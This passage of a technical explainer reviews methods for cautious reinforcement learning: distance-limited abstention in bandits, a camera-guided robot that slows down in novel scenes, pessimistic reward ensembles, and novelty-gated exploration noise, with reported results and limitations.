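The first term covers mistakes inside the limit, including harmful attempts and errors from cells too coarse to separate good inputs from slightly bad ones. The second covers the reward lost by always abstaining outside the limit, where the agent may miss up to 1 per round and never find out.

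The effect of the second term depends on how the inputs are distributed. If they follow a bell curve with variance 5, practically none of 500,000 inputs fall outside the limit. A Cauchy distribution with scale 1 has a similar shape but far more extreme values, and about 24,000 inputs (4.8%) fall outside. If the policy would have worked everywhere, the agent loses about 24,000 in reward by staying inside the limit. If the reward is 1 − |x|, it loses nothing by staying inside, and it avoids inputs that would probably include at least one with |x| in the hundreds of thousands.

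The first term is much less informative for runs of this length. With one dimension and L = σ² = 1, it is about 2.2 million, more than four times the total reward available. If we ignore the unknown constant, it falls below the available reward only after about half a billion rounds, and far later with more dimensions.

Liaw and Plaut tested their algorithm in simulations that combined the two kinds of input with two reward functions, r = 1 and r = 1 − |x|, and ran each method ten times. When the reward was always 1, caution had no benefit, but their algorithm still performed well, as did a standard algorithm that explores without regard to distance. Both also did well with r = 1 − |x| and bell-curve inputs, where always committing would lose about 0.96 per round and always abstaining about 0.18.

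The methods differed most with r = 1 − |x| and Cauchy inputs. The standard algorithm tried its policy on extreme inputs and suffered huge losses, while the cautious one learned where to use it. So a distance limit is most useful when extreme inputs are fairly common and the policy fails badly on them. If either condition is missing, ordinary exploration may do just as well.

All these results assume that abstaining is safe, so they don't apply to machines that cannot simply stop. The agent also needs to know L and the noise level in advance. If L is too low, the agent may permanently rule out cells where committing would have been worthwhile.

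### A robot that slows down in strange places

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) used novelty detection to decide when a real robot that steered by camera should rely on its neural network. The network guided the robot in familiar surroundings, while an autoencoder checked whether each image resembled the training images. When the autoencoder reconstructed an image poorly, the robot switched to a slower, safe behaviour that did not depend on the network. In familiar types of environment, the robot could drive 50% faster with the network than with the safe behaviour alone. In new types, it could safely collect images and use them for further training.

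The robot's fallback keeps it moving, so a false alarm slows it down but doesn't stop it from working or gathering evidence about the new place. This avoids much of the problem that keeps other restrained agents from correcting their caution. But the 50% gain measures the benefit of an open gate in places where it should be open. It does not measure how often the gate would stay open in places where the network is unreliable.

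*Learning to Be Cautious* (2025) removes the designated fallback. The agent has an ensemble of networks that estimate the reward of each action, and it looks for a policy that does well on average under the most pessimistic of these estimates. Suppose the robot at the landing can drive on or turn back, and its ensemble has ten networks. Eight estimate a reward of 0.6 for driving on and two estimate −1, while all ten estimate 0.2 for turning back. Driving on has the higher average, at 0.28. If the agent considers only the two lowest estimates for each option, turning back is better, because 0.2 is higher than −1.

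The agent can discover a cautious action in this way without being told which action is safe. The paper demonstrated this in a series of tasks where the cautious choice became less and less obvious. Since no threshold separates familiar from novel states, a miss here means that all the networks overestimate the same dangerous action. Pessimism about disagreement does not help in that case, because the networks agree.

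### Adding noise where the state is novel

*Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, published in September 2026, uses novelty in the opposite direction. Its controller usually gives a robot policy more random noise in novel states, because the policy still has something to learn there. It has no fallback. A second signal estimates whether the policy is likely to succeed from the current state, and the two together determine the noise level:

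| | Success looks likely | Success looks unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged familiar** | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| **Judged novel** | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The aim is to prevent a policy from losing skills while it continues to train. If its success rate on a task drops to zero, it may never again receive the reward that would let it relearn the task. This resembles a trap state, except that the agent's own policy, rather than its environment, traps it.

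The researchers trained a policy with 450 million parameters on seven simulated household tasks at once. They compared their controller with a fixed noise level of 0.25 and with noise chosen by a trained network. They ran each method three times for 200 training rounds. They counted a task as lost if its success rate over the last five evaluations was less than half its starting value.

| Noise | Tasks lost in each run, out of 7 | Final success rate in each run |
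|---|---|---|
| Controller | 0, 0, 0 | 59%, 56%, 59% |
| Fixed at 0.25 | 4, 1, 0 | 32%, 47%, 51% |
| Chosen by a trained network | 4, 6, 5 | 32%, 17%, 26% |

None of the methods improved the policy's initial success rate of 65%. The controller preserved skills that the other methods often lost. However, with only three runs each, the controller and fixed noise did not differ significantly in the number of runs that lost a task (p = 0.40).

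The controller's noise averaged about 0.24, close to the fixed level, so less noise overall does not explain the result. The controller set noise at 0.27 to 0.29 on the tasks that were hardest for the policy and about 0.18 on the easiest. Of two runs with noise fixed at 0.15, one lost no tasks and the other lost two. In a separate pair of runs with higher numerical precision, which allowed the policy to change faster, the run with the controller lost three tasks and the run with fixed noise lost all seven. On eight tasks from other benchmarks, the controller brought no reliable improvement and did worse on two.

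The experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from detecting novelty. The researchers tested the controller only as a whole, did not tune its thresholds, and did not measure how often it misjudged a state. The novelty threshold flags about a tenth of states however many are truly novel, so if only 1% were, at most about a tenth of the flags could be correct. The threshold also uses an average that covers only about the last 100 scores, so "novel" means unusual compared with the last few moments, and a robot that stayed in a strange room would soon stop flagging it.

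These errors matter little in the simulated tasks, since each one only changes the amount of noise. If success looks likely, a false alarm raises the noise from 0.12 to 0.30 and a miss lowers it from 0.30 to 0.12. The researchers would like a controller to be more careful when the robot is touching something, because noise can ruin a grasp, but theirs cannot detect contact. The same rule would make the delivery robot move most erratically at an unfamiliar stair landing where it predicted failure.
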